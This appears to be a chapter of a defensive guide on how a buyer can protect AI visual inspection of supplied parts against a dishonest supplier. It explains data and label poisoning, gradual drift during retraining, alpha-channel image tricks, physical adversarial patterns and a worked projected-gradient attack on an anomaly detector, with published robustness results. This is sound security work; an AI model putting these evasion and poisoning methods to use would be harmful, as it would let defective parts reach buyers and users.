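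A supplier with access to the files could replace the picture of a bad part with one of a good part, so image transparency helps it only if a person also looks at the file. For instance, someone checking the archive could see a picture that matches the real part when the model had received a different one. Someone labelling training images could approve what looks like a clean surface while the model learns from a scratched one.

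Jiang and colleagues detect such files by measuring how much the picture a model would receive differs from the one a person would see on a white background. On 1,000 normal and 1,000 deceptive images, this method reached an AUROC of 0.998. At the threshold they chose, it missed 4.6% of the deceptive images and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the normal ones, which would mean about 320 false alarms per 10,000 normal images.

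An inspection camera has no use for transparency, so a buyer has the simpler option of discarding the alpha channel as soon as a file arrives, before any person or program opens it, and keeping only that version. People then see the same picture as the model, including anything the transparency had hidden. Removing the channel early is essential because the attack relies on models discarding it while people still see its effect. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated and Robust Vision System for Internal and External Thread Defect Detection*, claim that most industrial models accept the alpha channel without removing it. That conflicts with Xia and Chen's count, though they looked at general-purpose systems. A buyer can check its own system by sending a partly transparent test file through it and comparing the output at each step.

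Blocking alpha-channel attacks does not protect against altered parts. A metal bracket has no alpha channel, and a mark on its surface changes the image that both people and models see. The detector's AUC of 0.998 therefore does not measure how well a buyer would catch a physical alteration.

### Custody of the camera, the files and the gate

The picture file is only one link between the part and the inspection decision. In the Drachten system that Anastasiou and colleagues describe, the old images sit on an external server, where a person trains the model and then copies it by hand to the industrial server beside the line. For the camera and each server, a buyer should be able to name the person who controls it and explain how someone would notice if it were changed.

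The camera is the hardest to protect when it stands in the supplier's plant. Rahman and Shafae warn that someone could tamper with inspection sensors to feed false data to the quality system and bypass the check. They add that an attacker who knows how badly a sensor is calibrated can hide changes within its margin of error. A slightly blurred lens might also hide fine scratches. Seals on the housing make tampering easier to spot. The buyer can also send a test plate with marks of known sizes and have the camera photograph it at random times. If the smallest mark fades from the pictures, the lens, the lamps or the focus has changed.

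A *digital signature* lets the buyer detect changes made to a picture after the camera took it. The camera uses a secret key to compute a short code from the whole file, and the buyer's computer checks that the code still matches. Changing even one pixel breaks the match. But a signature doesn't prove that the picture is of the right part, so a supplier could photograph the same good chassis 30 times and obtain 30 valid signatures. To prevent this, each picture needs to show a serial number that is hard to move from one part to another, and the numbers have to match those on the parts that arrive.

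A supplier with write access to the industrial server could fool the inspection without understanding the model, by raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.50. The buyer should therefore keep its own copies of the trained model and the threshold, and compare them with the ones in use.

Finally, an inspection system can judge every part correctly and still let bad parts through if the wrong ones are removed. Rahman and Shafae describe a bottling line on which a robotic arm pushes badly filled bottles off the conveyor. If an attacker delays the arm by a few seconds, the bad bottle continues and the arm removes a good one. The images, scores and reject count all look normal, but the reject bin will contain good bottles, so the buyer should examine some rejects as well as some accepted parts.

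A buyer who inspects at its own dock can spend less on seals and signatures and more on checking the parts themselves. The training data needs protection wherever the inspection happens.

### Who should label the training images

In *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and the Finnish research centre VTT compared two ways to poison an inspection model. They trained a popular object detection model on images from a steel manufacturer, corrupting the images in some runs and, in others, the labels, which record each defect's type and location.

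Corrupted labels did much more harm than corrupted images. They led to serious errors in the size and criticality of defects even when the researchers had compromised less than 12% of the whole training set. Corrupted images had little effect even when they made up more than half of a single class. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they have different bases, but the contrast is still striking. This is probably because a wrong label directly teaches the model a wrong answer, whereas an altered image with the right label still teaches it roughly the right one.

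Errors in estimating size can lead to escapes because many buyers tolerate small flaws, and a model that has learned to underestimate scratches will pass some that are over the limit. It matters even more to a buyer whether poisoned labels also make the model miss defects entirely. The researchers tested for this too, but the main findings in their abstract concern size and criticality.

The finding about images shouldn't reassure a buyer who uses an anomaly detector. The only label such a model gets is the decision to include a picture among the good ones, so a flawed part in the training set is a mislabelled part. For the detector trained on the first 50 chassis delivered, six flawed ones would make 12% of the labels wrong. The harm wouldn't necessarily match the steel result, since the models work differently, but this is a reason to treat the choice of training parts as seriously as labelling.

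The buyer should therefore choose labelers whom the supplier neither employs nor pays. They should examine the physical part, because an image can be misleading and the supplier may have chosen a flattering angle. The supplier's engineers often know best which marks are harmless, and the buyer can ask for their opinion in writing before deciding. If the supplier provides sample defects, the buyer should relabel them from scratch.

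A second person can then relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are wrong, that chance falls to 39%, and the buyer needs a sample of about 300 to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the second person recognises every error. A supplier would probably concentrate on one kind of borderline defect, so it makes sense to check more labels in any group where "good" and "defective" are hard to tell apart.

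Retraining can give a supplier a way to influence the detector. Rahman and Shafae warn that an attacker can introduce changes gradually while a detection system is learning, until the system treats them as normal. A buyer who updates a detector every month with recently accepted parts runs this risk. Suppose each update lets through scratches 5% longer than the last. After a year the limit has risen by 80%, though no single month's change looked alarming. To catch this, the buyer can keep a fixed set of good and defective parts locked away and test every new version of the model on them before use.

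### A completed threat model for a stamped bracket

In this invented example, a supplier stamps 200,000 steel brackets a month and sells them for €0.80 each. About 0.5% of them, or 1,000 brackets, have cracks or heavy burrs. The supplier can't repair a crack, and scrap steel brings €0.10 per bracket, so it gains €0.70 for each defective bracket that passes inspection, or €700 a month if all 1,000 pass. It also spends €4,000 a month sharpening the stamping die, the tool that cuts the steel. If it could sharpen the die every other month without the buyer noticing the extra burrs, it would save an average of €2,000 a month. The buyer inspects the brackets at its own dock with an anomaly detector.

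| Point | The buyer's answer |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get brackets with cracks and burrs accepted, and sharpen the die half as often |
| Knowledge | The type of detector and the camera angle, from set-up meetings. It doesn't have the model file or the threshold, but can train a rough copy on its own brackets |
| Feedback | A weekly list of defects in an inspector's words, with no scores or inspection images |
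| What it can touch | The surface of every bracket, the grouping into lots, and the brackets it delivers for training. It has no access to the camera, files or labels |
| Cost per part | Must stay below €0.70 for an existing defect. Treating a whole batch at once may cost far less than handling single brackets |
| Risk if caught | Altered brackets stay with the buyer as evidence, but the supplier may be able to pass off an alteration as residue from production |

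The buyer can use the table to decide which defenses to pay for. Signing the image files would add little here, because the supplier can't reach them. The supplier can reach the training brackets, so an engineer should examine each one under magnification and take some from a run made just after the die was sharpened. The buyer should also train a copy of the detector, as the supplier could, and see whether alterations that fool the copy also fool the original. The test should use only alterations that the supplier could plausibly make to a steel surface.

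Fine cracks are a sensible defect to test first. Jiang and colleagues also applied ordinary pixel changes of increasing strength to images of four kinds of steel defect. At the strongest setting, the detection score for crazing, a network of fine cracks, fell from 0.81 to 0.59, while the score for scratches fell only from 0.88 to 0.78. These results suggest an order for the tests, but because the changes were digital, they can't predict how real brackets will do.

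If the buyer later moved the camera to the supplier's press line to save freight, several of these answers would no longer be true. The supplier would see each decision within seconds and could resubmit the same bracket as often as it liked, so the buyer would need to redo the table before the move.

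## Deciding how far a part's surface can plausibly be altered

Wherever the inspection takes place, the supplier can alter the surface of its own parts. Before testing a model against such alterations, the buyer has to decide how large an alteration to allow for. If the limit is too small, the test will miss changes that a supplier could easily make. If it's too large, the buyer will spend money defending against changes that would ruin the part. Researchers call this limit the *perturbation budget*, and the one they usually choose suits image files better than physical parts.

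### The usual budget

The usual budget caps the change to each pixel. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original picture and x′ᵢ its brightness after the attack, then

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) applies a budget of this sort to anomaly detectors. The attacker changes the picture of a defective part in small steps, each of which lowers the anomaly score, and must keep the total change within ε at every step. This cap is meant to preserve what the picture shows. If the defect is still in it, a model that passes the part has made a mistake.

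Most cameras store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. Setting ε = 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two grey levels, or 0.8% of the range, so a pixel at 150 may end up anywhere from 148 to 152.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) also lists two other measures of change, the number of pixels that differ and the overall distance between the two pictures. The choice of measure matters a lot, because a budget of 2/255 allows all 10,000 pixels of a picture to shift by two levels but rules out a speck of dust that darkens a single pixel by ten.

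### Why a change smaller than the noise can matter

Two grey levels is less than the random variation in a bright pixel. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel collects a slightly different number of electrons in each picture of the same scene. This variation, called *shot noise*, is about the square root of the count. If a camera's pixels read 255 when they hold 10,000 electrons, a nearly full pixel varies by about 100 electrons between pictures, which is 1%, or 2.5 grey levels.

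As in the earlier example, random changes mostly cancel out, so a coordinated pattern can outweigh the noise even if it changes each pixel less. If 10,000 pixels affect the score equally strongly, noise of 2.5 levels per pixel adds up to about √10,000 × 2.5 = 250 units, while a well-aimed pattern of two levels per pixel adds up to 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 units, 80 times as much.

This works only if each change lands on the right pixel. A pattern might consist of alternating light and dark cells, each one pixel wide. If the part stops half a pixel to the left, each pixel covers half a light cell and half a dark one, and the pattern cancels out. If it stops a whole pixel to the left, light cells fall where dark ones should be. In a simple model with a fixed weight for each pixel, the pattern would then raise the score instead of lowering it.

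Coarser patterns lose less of their effect when they are misaligned. If the cells are ten pixels wide, a shift of one pixel puts a tenth of the pattern in the wrong place, where it works against the rest and leaves 90% − 10% = 80% of the effect. Lighting can also spoil a pattern. Tilting a glossy part by one degree turns its reflection by two degrees, and if the highlight raises an area to the maximum pixel value of 255, the camera can't record any pattern there.

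### From the file to the surface

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, separate what happens to a pattern when someone makes it from what happens when a camera records it. In their notation, the model receives

x + R(M(δ), c),

where δ is the pattern as designed, M is what manufacturing turns it into, and R is what the camera makes of that under conditions c. A digital attack sends δ straight to the model. They conclude that a small ε rarely survives both steps, which is why most physical attacks use bold patches instead of faint noise.

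*AdvScene* (2026) lists what a physical pattern has to survive: printing, camera capture, sensor noise, and changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting. A part inspected at the buyer's dock has also been through packing and transport, so the pattern must survive rubbing, dust and oil too.

Manufacturing errors can be large. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scanned colours with the intended ones. On the standard scale of colour difference, ΔE, a difference of 1 is roughly the smallest that people can see when two colours are side by side. Half of the printed colours were off by more than 14.4, and one in 20 by more than 24.9.

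An attacker can get round printing error by printing a colour chart first and designing the pattern only from colours the printer can produce. When Shrestha and colleagues did this, their simulated attack became stronger against three of six models of one type and weaker against some other models. Printing error therefore means that a careful supplier has to do a calibration run, but it doesn't reliably weaken the attack.

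### A printer that attacks a scanner

An experiment on voting papers suggests that attacks made of small pixel changes can sometimes be carried out physically, although *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) states that they can't.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest firm that prints ballots. Much like a parts supplier, the firm controls the surface while someone else owns the scanner. It prints a faint pattern inside an empty bubble to make the bubble count as a vote. The researchers attacked six models they had trained themselves, using a pattern that changed pixels by up to 16 grey levels (6.3% of the range), which they judged too faint to notice on paper. On the image files, all six models misread every one of 500 empty bubbles.

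They then printed the bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them and corrected the alignment. These are the shares of empty bubbles that each model misread after printing:

| Model | No pattern | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a simple linear model) | 15.2% | 1.6% | 77.4% | 100% |
| CaiT | 0% | 0% | 2.6% | 86.4% |
| Twins | 0% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
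| ResNet-20 | 0.6% | 0% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Printing removed most of the effect at four levels and left two models untouched even at 16. But it left the attack on CaiT largely intact. How a model did on the files gave little idea of how it would do on paper, so a buyer can't rank models by digital tests alone. (The support vector machine misread 15% of the bubbles that had no pattern, so its figures partly reflect a poor model.)

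A better-equipped attacker might do more damage. Laser printers add noise because they imitate grey with black dots, and Mahmood and colleagues say commercial offset printing would add less. They also put a network in front of each model to clean up the scans, but they didn't account for it in their attack.

However, the ballot printer adds a mark, whereas a supplier wants to hide one. Mahmood and colleagues tested hiding marks only on image files, where it was often harder than adding them. At 16 levels, four of the six models misread all the empty bubbles but hardly any of the filled ones. A filled bubble is a bold mark, and a bold defect may be similarly hard to hide with a faint pattern. Defects that already score close to the threshold need a much smaller change.

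### What printed patterns have done to other cameras

Most physical experiments use people, cars or road signs. To make a pattern work under varied conditions, researchers optimise it over many simulated views. A computer shifts, turns, dims and blurs the pattern at random, and keeps the edits to the pattern that help on average. The result tolerates variation, but in any single view it can't be stronger than a pattern made for that view alone. *AdvScene* points out that this method improves the pattern but doesn't establish how well it will work once it is in place.

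Some printed patterns do work. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success rates after printing and photographing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the same for patterns that people wear, but from only 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of only 83%, as with the fabric detector that found 20 defects out of 20.

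The worn patterns were strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres. Similarly, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, rose from 60% back to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Inspection cameras work at close range, so distance won't protect buyers much.

Other patterns were fragile. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) built patterns from patches of solid colour, which hold up better than single pixels when the picture shrinks. On image files, their best pattern cut a person detector's average precision from 100% to 16%, while random noise of the same size cut it only to 92%. Patterns with fewer than about 1,000 patches had little effect.

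They then showed the patterns on a screen attached to life-size cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres. The effect generally weakened with distance, though erratically, and it depended on lighting, position and angle. They also tried the patterns on models they hadn't designed them for. These attacks partly worked on digital files, but the physical results "were not good enough to be reported". A supplier without the inspection model's file would also have to use patterns designed for a different model.

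A printed stop sign in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) was just as specific to its target. It fooled the model it was made for when the test car was 25 and 20 metres away, but a second model using the same camera still detected the sign.

Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on toy cars and had no successes at all. But this doesn't show that printing destroyed the attack. Their trial can only rule out a success rate above 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%. (No successes in about 21 attempts would give that limit at 95% confidence.)

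Their simulations also included a control, an ordinary design of the same size as the optimised pattern. In one case, the optimised pattern hid the vehicle from a detector 5.3% of the time and the ordinary design 3.4%, so most of the apparent success came from putting anything at all on the roof. A buyer who tests altered parts should likewise include some parts with a meaningless mark of the same size as the alteration.

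*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes paper patterns on and around cars, filmed from 40 and 60 metres up, in sun and shade, with some of the cars moving. By contrast, an inspection station holds every part in the same place under the same lamps to make inspection repeatable. This also makes an attack easier to repeat, because a supplier can design for a much narrower range of views. Varying the lighting angle from day to day, as suggested earlier for keeping settings secret, widens that range again.

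The type of model probably favours the buyer. A person detector is built to find people, so it wouldn't flag a colourful square. An anomaly detector would give a bold patch a high score, which the patch would then have to cancel out. None of these experiments tested this on a physical part, so a buyer can be somewhat optimistic but should still run the test.

### The limits that bind a supplier

Researchers usually allow only small changes because they want people not to notice them. Wang and colleagues relax this for physical attacks, where a pattern may be visible as long as it isn't conspicuous. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that restrict only the pattern's area. But on an automated line, people may never look at a part that has passed. If so, a supplier can use changes that anyone would see, and a test limited to invisible changes will underestimate what the supplier can do.

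One limit on the supplier is the engineering drawing, which may set tolerances for colour, gloss (how strongly the surface reflects like a mirror) and roughness (the average height of its bumps and grooves). The buyer can translate a colour tolerance into grey levels. A mid-grey surface made lighter by ΔE 1 reflects about 4.6% more light. If it normally reads 150 on a camera that responds in proportion to light, it would then read about 157. Even a colour tolerance as strict as ΔE 1 therefore allows a change of about seven levels, over three times the usual budget of two.

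Tolerances on gloss and roughness are harder to convert into changes in the image, because their effect depends on the lamps. Under light from a low angle, a polished surface can look dark and a slightly rough one bright, though both are the same colour. The buyer has to photograph samples from both ends of the tolerance and measure how much the images differ.

A tolerance stops a dishonest supplier only if somebody checks parts against it. Even an unchecked tolerance has some value, because a part that breaks it is out of specification whether or not the buyer can prove intent. Colour meters average over a spot that is often several millimetres wide, so light and dark areas inside the spot can cancel out. A buyer who relies on a colour tolerance should therefore limit the variation across the surface as well as the average.

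Later steps in production limit the supplier too. A coating that changes how a part looks to the camera may also keep glue from sticking or stop the part from fitting, and a worker at assembly may notice a stain that passed automated inspection. The buyer should list which surfaces somebody will touch, join or look at after inspection, because the supplier has the most freedom to alter the others.

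Cost and the evidence left behind also limit how a supplier can plausibly alter a part. The cost per part must stay below the gain from passing a defect. Mahmood and colleagues note that a printer can reuse one attack pattern on every ballot. Reusing a pattern would also save a parts supplier money, but the same mark in the same place on 30 defective chassis is hard to explain as an accident. Varying the pattern hides the repetition but costs more.

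Attack patterns may also stand out statistically. Zhang and colleagues compared them with 16 ordinary image patches and found much stronger contrast in the attack patterns at nearly every scale of detail. But the ordinary patches came from photographs of people, and brushed steel also has plenty of fine contrast. Anyone who wanted to use this difference as evidence would first need to repeat the comparison on good parts.

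### Covering a defect instead of misleading the model

In the cases so far, the defect was visible in the picture and the model misclassified it. A supplier can also cover the defect, as the dealers in refinished chips did by sanding and coating them. If a covered crack looks exactly like sound material to the camera, the model misses it because the picture contains no information that would reveal it.

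No model can then tell the two apart. If covered defects and good parts produce the same range of pictures, any model must pass them at the same rate:

P(pass | covered defect) = P(pass | good part).

At a false reject rate of 1%, the model passes 99% of the covered defects, and its AUROC for telling them from good parts is 50%, no better than chance. Training on pictures of covered defects can't help, because to reject half of them, the model would have to reject half of the good parts as well.

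Real coverings are often imperfect. A filled crack may still reflect light a little differently, and a better model or a lower lamp could then reveal it. A buyer can test this by showing experienced inspectors enlarged pictures of altered and good parts in random order. If the inspectors can pick out the altered parts, the pictures still contain something for a model to learn. Otherwise, the information may be missing from the pictures, and the buyer should try other lighting before turning to a different kind of measurement, such as X-rays.

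Covering a defect can be a legitimate repair, as when a scratch matters only because it looks bad. But filling a crack in a bracket doesn't restore the bracket's strength. The buyer therefore needs to decide for each type of defect whether appearance is the actual requirement or only a sign of an underlying problem.

For defects of the second type, covering is probably the greater danger. It requires no knowledge of the model and no trial and error, and it also fools people. It works just as well after the buyer retrains the model, and making the model harder to mislead doesn't prevent it if the buyer still relies on the same picture.

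### A worked budget for the shaver chassis

The table shows how far a supplier could plausibly alter the surface of a grey plastic chassis to mislead the model, given that the buyer inspects the part at its own dock. All the figures are invented or calculated from invented ones, and the last column shows which.

| Entry | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Face that the camera sees | 60 × 40 mm = 2,400 mm² | Assumption |
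| Logo area and surfaces that fit against other parts | 1,200 mm² | Assumption |
| Area open to change | 1,200 mm² | Calculated |
| Camera scale | 0.1 mm per pixel | Assumption |
| Positioning error | 1 pixel | Assumption |
| Smallest useful cell | 1 × 1 mm, or 10 × 10 pixels | Chosen to keep 80% of the effect |
| Number of cells | 1,200 | Calculated |
| Contrast if someone measures colour | 7 levels either way | Calculated from an assumed tolerance of ΔE 1 |
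| Contrast if nobody does | About 35 levels either way | Calculated, assuming that assembly workers notice ΔE 5 |
| Gain from a passed defect | €0.60 | Earlier example |
| Return freight for a rejected chassis | €0.10 | Assumption |
| Success rate of the alteration | 50% | Assumption |
| Highest cost per chassis worth paying | €0.25 | Calculated |

The usual budget would let the attacker change 120,000 separate pixels over the same area, by two levels each. The physical budget allows more contrast but only 1,200 cells of 100 pixels. For a rough comparison, assume that neighbouring pixels affect the score in unrelated directions. The effects of the pixels in a cell then mostly cancel out, and the cell has about the same effect as ten pixels chosen individually. The physical budget comes to 1,200 × 10 × 7 = 84,000 units, against 120,000 × 2 = 240,000 for the usual one. If nobody measures colour,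 the physical budget rises to 420,000. Whether the usual test is too harsh or too lenient could therefore depend on whether there is a colour check. In real models, neighbouring pixels often affect the score in the same direction, which would make the physical pattern stronger than this estimate.

The cost limit comes from the success rate. If p is the share of altered chassis that pass, c is the cost of altering one, and the supplier can still reprint those that come back, its gain per chassis over honest reprinting is

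0.60p − 0.10(1 − p) − c.

If the alteration works half the time (p = 50%), the supplier gains €0.25 per bad print, minus the alteration's cost c. Below a success rate of about 14%, the supplier loses money even if the alteration is free. If the alteration makes reprinting impossible, each failure costs another €1.30, and even a free alteration has to work more than 70% of the time to be profitable. An alteration that costs €0.10 and works half the time would earn €225 a month on 1,500 bad prints, so the supplier would need 22 months to recover the €5,000 spent finding it.

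The budget doesn't cover hidden cracks. A crack 5 mm long and 0.2 mm wide takes up only 1 mm², and the supplier can hide it just by making it match the surface around it.

A buyer can replace most of the assumptions with measurements. The drawing gives the areas and tolerances. Photographing one chassis 20 times, taking it out of the holder each time, shows the positioning error. The success rate is harder to measure because it requires tests on altered parts. Until the buyer has those results, it's safer to work with a range. The most a supplier could afford to spend on each chassis runs from almost nothing at a success rate of 15% to €0.60 at 100%.

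## Testing how easily the inspection model is fooled

Once a buyer has set a budget, it can search for the most damaging change that the budget allows and check whether the model still rejects the part. The standard search method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It works on image files, so it takes little effort to run, but it assumes the attacker knows everything about the model and can set each pixel exactly.

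### The PGD test step by step

An anomaly detector gives a picture x an anomaly score A(x), and the supplier wants that score to fall below the threshold. PGD starts from the picture of a defective part and repeats one operation:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ − α · sign(∇A(xₜ))].

The *gradient*, ∇A(xₜ), lists how fast the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. Software used to train neural networks can compute it for all pixels at once. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and the minus sign in front of it makes each pixel move in the direction that lowers the score. The step size α sets how far the pixels move. The *projection*, Π, moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value.

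Ignoring the size of the gradient makes sense because the budget caps the change to each pixel separately. Even a pixel with little influence on the score can be changed by the full amount without reducing how much the others can change.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness 100 and 150, and the score is

A = 0.47 + 0.04(p₁ − 100) − 0.03(p₂ − 150).

The detector rejects the part because its score of 0.47 is above the threshold of 0.35. The budget is ε = 2 grey levels and the step size is α = 1.5.

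1. The gradient is (0.04, −0.03), so its signs are +1 and −1. The first pixel darkens to 98.5 and the second brightens to 151.5. The score falls to 0.365, and the detector still rejects the part.
2. The signs are the same, so the pixels move to 97 and 153. Each is now three levels from its original value, and the projection brings them back to 98 and 152. The score is 0.33, and the part passes.

Real scores don't change in straight lines, so the signs can flip as the picture changes. Testers therefore take many small steps. If the steps are too small, the pixels never reach the edge of the budget. With 20 steps and a budget of eight levels, each step has to be at least 0.4 levels. If the steps are too large, the pixels jump back and forth between the two edges.

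The search can also get stuck. For example, the score might rise slightly when a pixel gets one level brighter but drop sharply at two levels. A search that starts from the original picture would darken the pixel and never find the drop. Testers therefore restart the search from several random points inside the budget and keep the lowest score they find. Even then, a failed search doesn't prove that the model is safe, since a better search might have succeeded.

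### Undefended detectors under attack

Mirzaei and colleagues ran this test on the MVTec AD pictures with a budget of 2/255, 1,000 steps and ten random starts. Three of the detectors they attacked had near-perfect scores on untouched pictures and no defence against attacks. PatchCore stores features from small patches of good pictures and measures how far each new patch is from its nearest match. ReContrast is related to the teacher-and-student design described earlier. DRAEM learns from good pictures with foreign textures blended in as artificial defects.

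| Detector | Average AUROC, untouched | Average AUROC, attacked | Lowest and highest category, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1% | 7.2% | 0.0% (screw) and 18.4% (carpet) |
| ReContrast | 99.5% | 6.1% | 1.6% (wood) and 19.8% (grid) |
| DRAEM | 98.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% (seven categories) and 5.3% (transistor) |

The detector with the best score on untouched pictures was no safer than the others, so a buyer can't use ordinary benchmark results to choose a model that resists attack. The type of part also made little difference. Even in the best category, AUROC under attack was below 20%.

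Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tested a detector closer to what a buyer might set up for a new supplier. It needs only a few pictures of good parts because it relies on DINOv2, a large, general-purpose image network that is already trained. Like PatchCore, it compares patches with a stored set of good ones. The gradient is unreliable because a tiny change to the picture can switch which stored patch is nearest, so they trained a small network on 50 more good pictures to predict the distances, then attacked through that network. With four reference pictures per product, the attack cut the detector's AUROC on MVTec AD from 97.5% to 25.8%.

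The attack on the DINOv2 detector had a budget of 8/255, four times as large as the one that brought PatchCore down to 7.2%. This doesn't show that the DINOv2 detector is sturdier. The attack took only 20 steps and lowered the average score of the defective patches, while the detector bases its decision on the worst 1% of patches, about ten out of 1,024. An attack aimed directly at those ten might have done more damage. When a vendor reports that its model withstood PGD, the buyer should therefore ask how many steps and restarts the vendor used, and whether the attack targeted the score the model uses to make its decision.

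### Why the attacked scores fall below chance

An AUROC of 7%, far below chance, means that the detector usually gives good pictures higher anomaly scores than defective ones. The figure is this low because the two research groups altered both the good and the defective pictures. For a good picture, the minus sign in the PGD formula becomes a plus, so the attack raises the score.

In the first threshold example, the five good shaver chassis scored 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, and the four defective ones scored 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. Suppose an attack can move any score by 0.24, and the threshold stays at 0.35.

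| | Untouched | Good and defective altered | Only defective altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Escapes (of 4 defective) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| False rejects (of 5 good) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Only the last column shows what a supplier would do. Its AUROC is 30 points higher than the middle column's, although exactly the same defective parts pass inspection. The published figures near zero reflect both escapes, which harm the buyer, and good parts being made to look defective, which this supplier would never do.

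The buyer's loss also depends on the threshold, which AUROC does not reflect. In the same example, with only the defective chassis altered, the number of escapes rises from zero to two at a threshold of 0.22 and from two to three at 0.50. The figure to ask for is the escape rate at the buyer's actual threshold, before and after the attack. In this example, that rate doubles from 25% to 50%.

Some researchers report results at a threshold, but they often choose it after the attack. Mirzaei and colleagues give the share of good pictures that a detector would flag if it had to catch 95% of the defective ones. Under attack, that share rises from 41.6% to 99.7% for Transformaly, another undefended detector. A buyer can't reset its threshold for an attack it hasn't noticed, so it has to fix the threshold on ordinary parts first, as it would in production, and then count how many altered parts pass.

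The other two assumptions are harder to correct for in software. The attack set every pixel independently and used the model's gradient, which a supplier has only if it gets hold of the model file. The collapse shows that a small, well-aimed change exists for almost every picture. Whether a supplier could find that change and put it on a real surface needs separate testing.

### How much ordinary degradation does

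A dirty lens or an ageing lamp can also change the image accidentally. Measuring how this affects the model's results gives the buyer a baseline to compare with deliberate attacks. If a dim lamp alone lets defects through, a supplier running the inspection at its own plant could get defective parts passed by dimming the lamp.

In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained a classifier to name six kinds of defect on steel surfaces and then degraded its 270 test pictures. They applied blur, a change in brightness and random noise, each with 70% probability, so about 97% of the pictures had at least one.

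| Degradation | Blur radius | Brightness change | Typical noise per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.26% |
| Mild | 0.6 pixels | up to 12% | 15 grey levels | 87.78% |
| Stronger | 1.2 pixels | up to 24% | 31 grey levels | 38.52% |
| Strongest | 1.8 pixels | up to 36% | 46 grey levels | 33.70% |

The classifier still got most pictures right with noise of 15 levels, over seven times the PGD budget of two. This is only a rough comparison because the models and measures differ, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which a coordinated pattern had a far larger effect than random noise.

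The accuracy figures can't be converted into escape rates, because every picture in the set shows a defect and an error means that the classifier named the wrong one. Such errors can still matter, because Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's prototype accepts scratches as minor and rejects parts with rolled-in scale. It would pass a scaled surface that the classifier confidently labelled a scratch. The prototype sends less confident answers to a person, as it did for 237 of the 270 undegraded pictures. With that much human review, few errors would reach the customer unseen, but the factory would save little labour.

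Anomaly detectors may fail in the opposite direction, by flagging good assemblies as faulty. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested detectors that check whether an assembly has the right parts in the right places. They left some test pictures unchanged, darkened others and shrank the object in the rest. The AUROC of two leading detectors fell sharply, from 97.7% to 68.1% for CSAD and from 96.4% to 62.3% for SALAD. Many pictures of good assemblies now got higher anomaly scores than a typical faulty one had before the changes. The detectors had learned what a good assembly looks like under one lamp at one distance, so they treated a change in either as a fault.

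In that case, the immediate effect is false rejects. These are less safe than a buyer might think, because if a line suddenly rejects a third of its good parts, somebody will soon raise the threshold, and more defects will escape. A supplier that controls the lamp could cause this deliberately.

Changes around the part can also lower a detector's scores. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision*, Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD pictures with random textures. The average scores of six detectors fell by about 2 to 17 points; PatchCore's fell from 98.2 to 89.1. A detector that had done worse than PatchCore on the plain backgrounds did best on the new ones, so the choice of detector should depend on how well the buyer can control the scene. In many inspection stations, a plain,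 clean holder is the cheaper remedy.

These changes were all made on a computer, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real ones. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also list results for photographs of aero-engine blades taken under physically different conditions. PatchCore's AUROC was 75.2% under the same conditions as in training, 74.6% in different light and 60.1% from a different angle. One data set isn't enough to show which change is worst, but the drop with viewing angle is a reason to inspect the holder as carefully as the lamps, particularly if the supplier's staff load the parts.

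### Vision-language models as inspectors

A *vision-language model* takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. It appeals to buyers because they can describe a defect instead of collecting examples of it. But there is little evidence on how easily a supplier could fool one. According to *RobustMAD* (2026), a test set for small vision-language models, researchers have studied the robustness of these inspectors far less than that of detectors that use only images. Its tests use degraded pictures and imperfectly worded questions, which are closer to ordinary factory conditions than to an attack.

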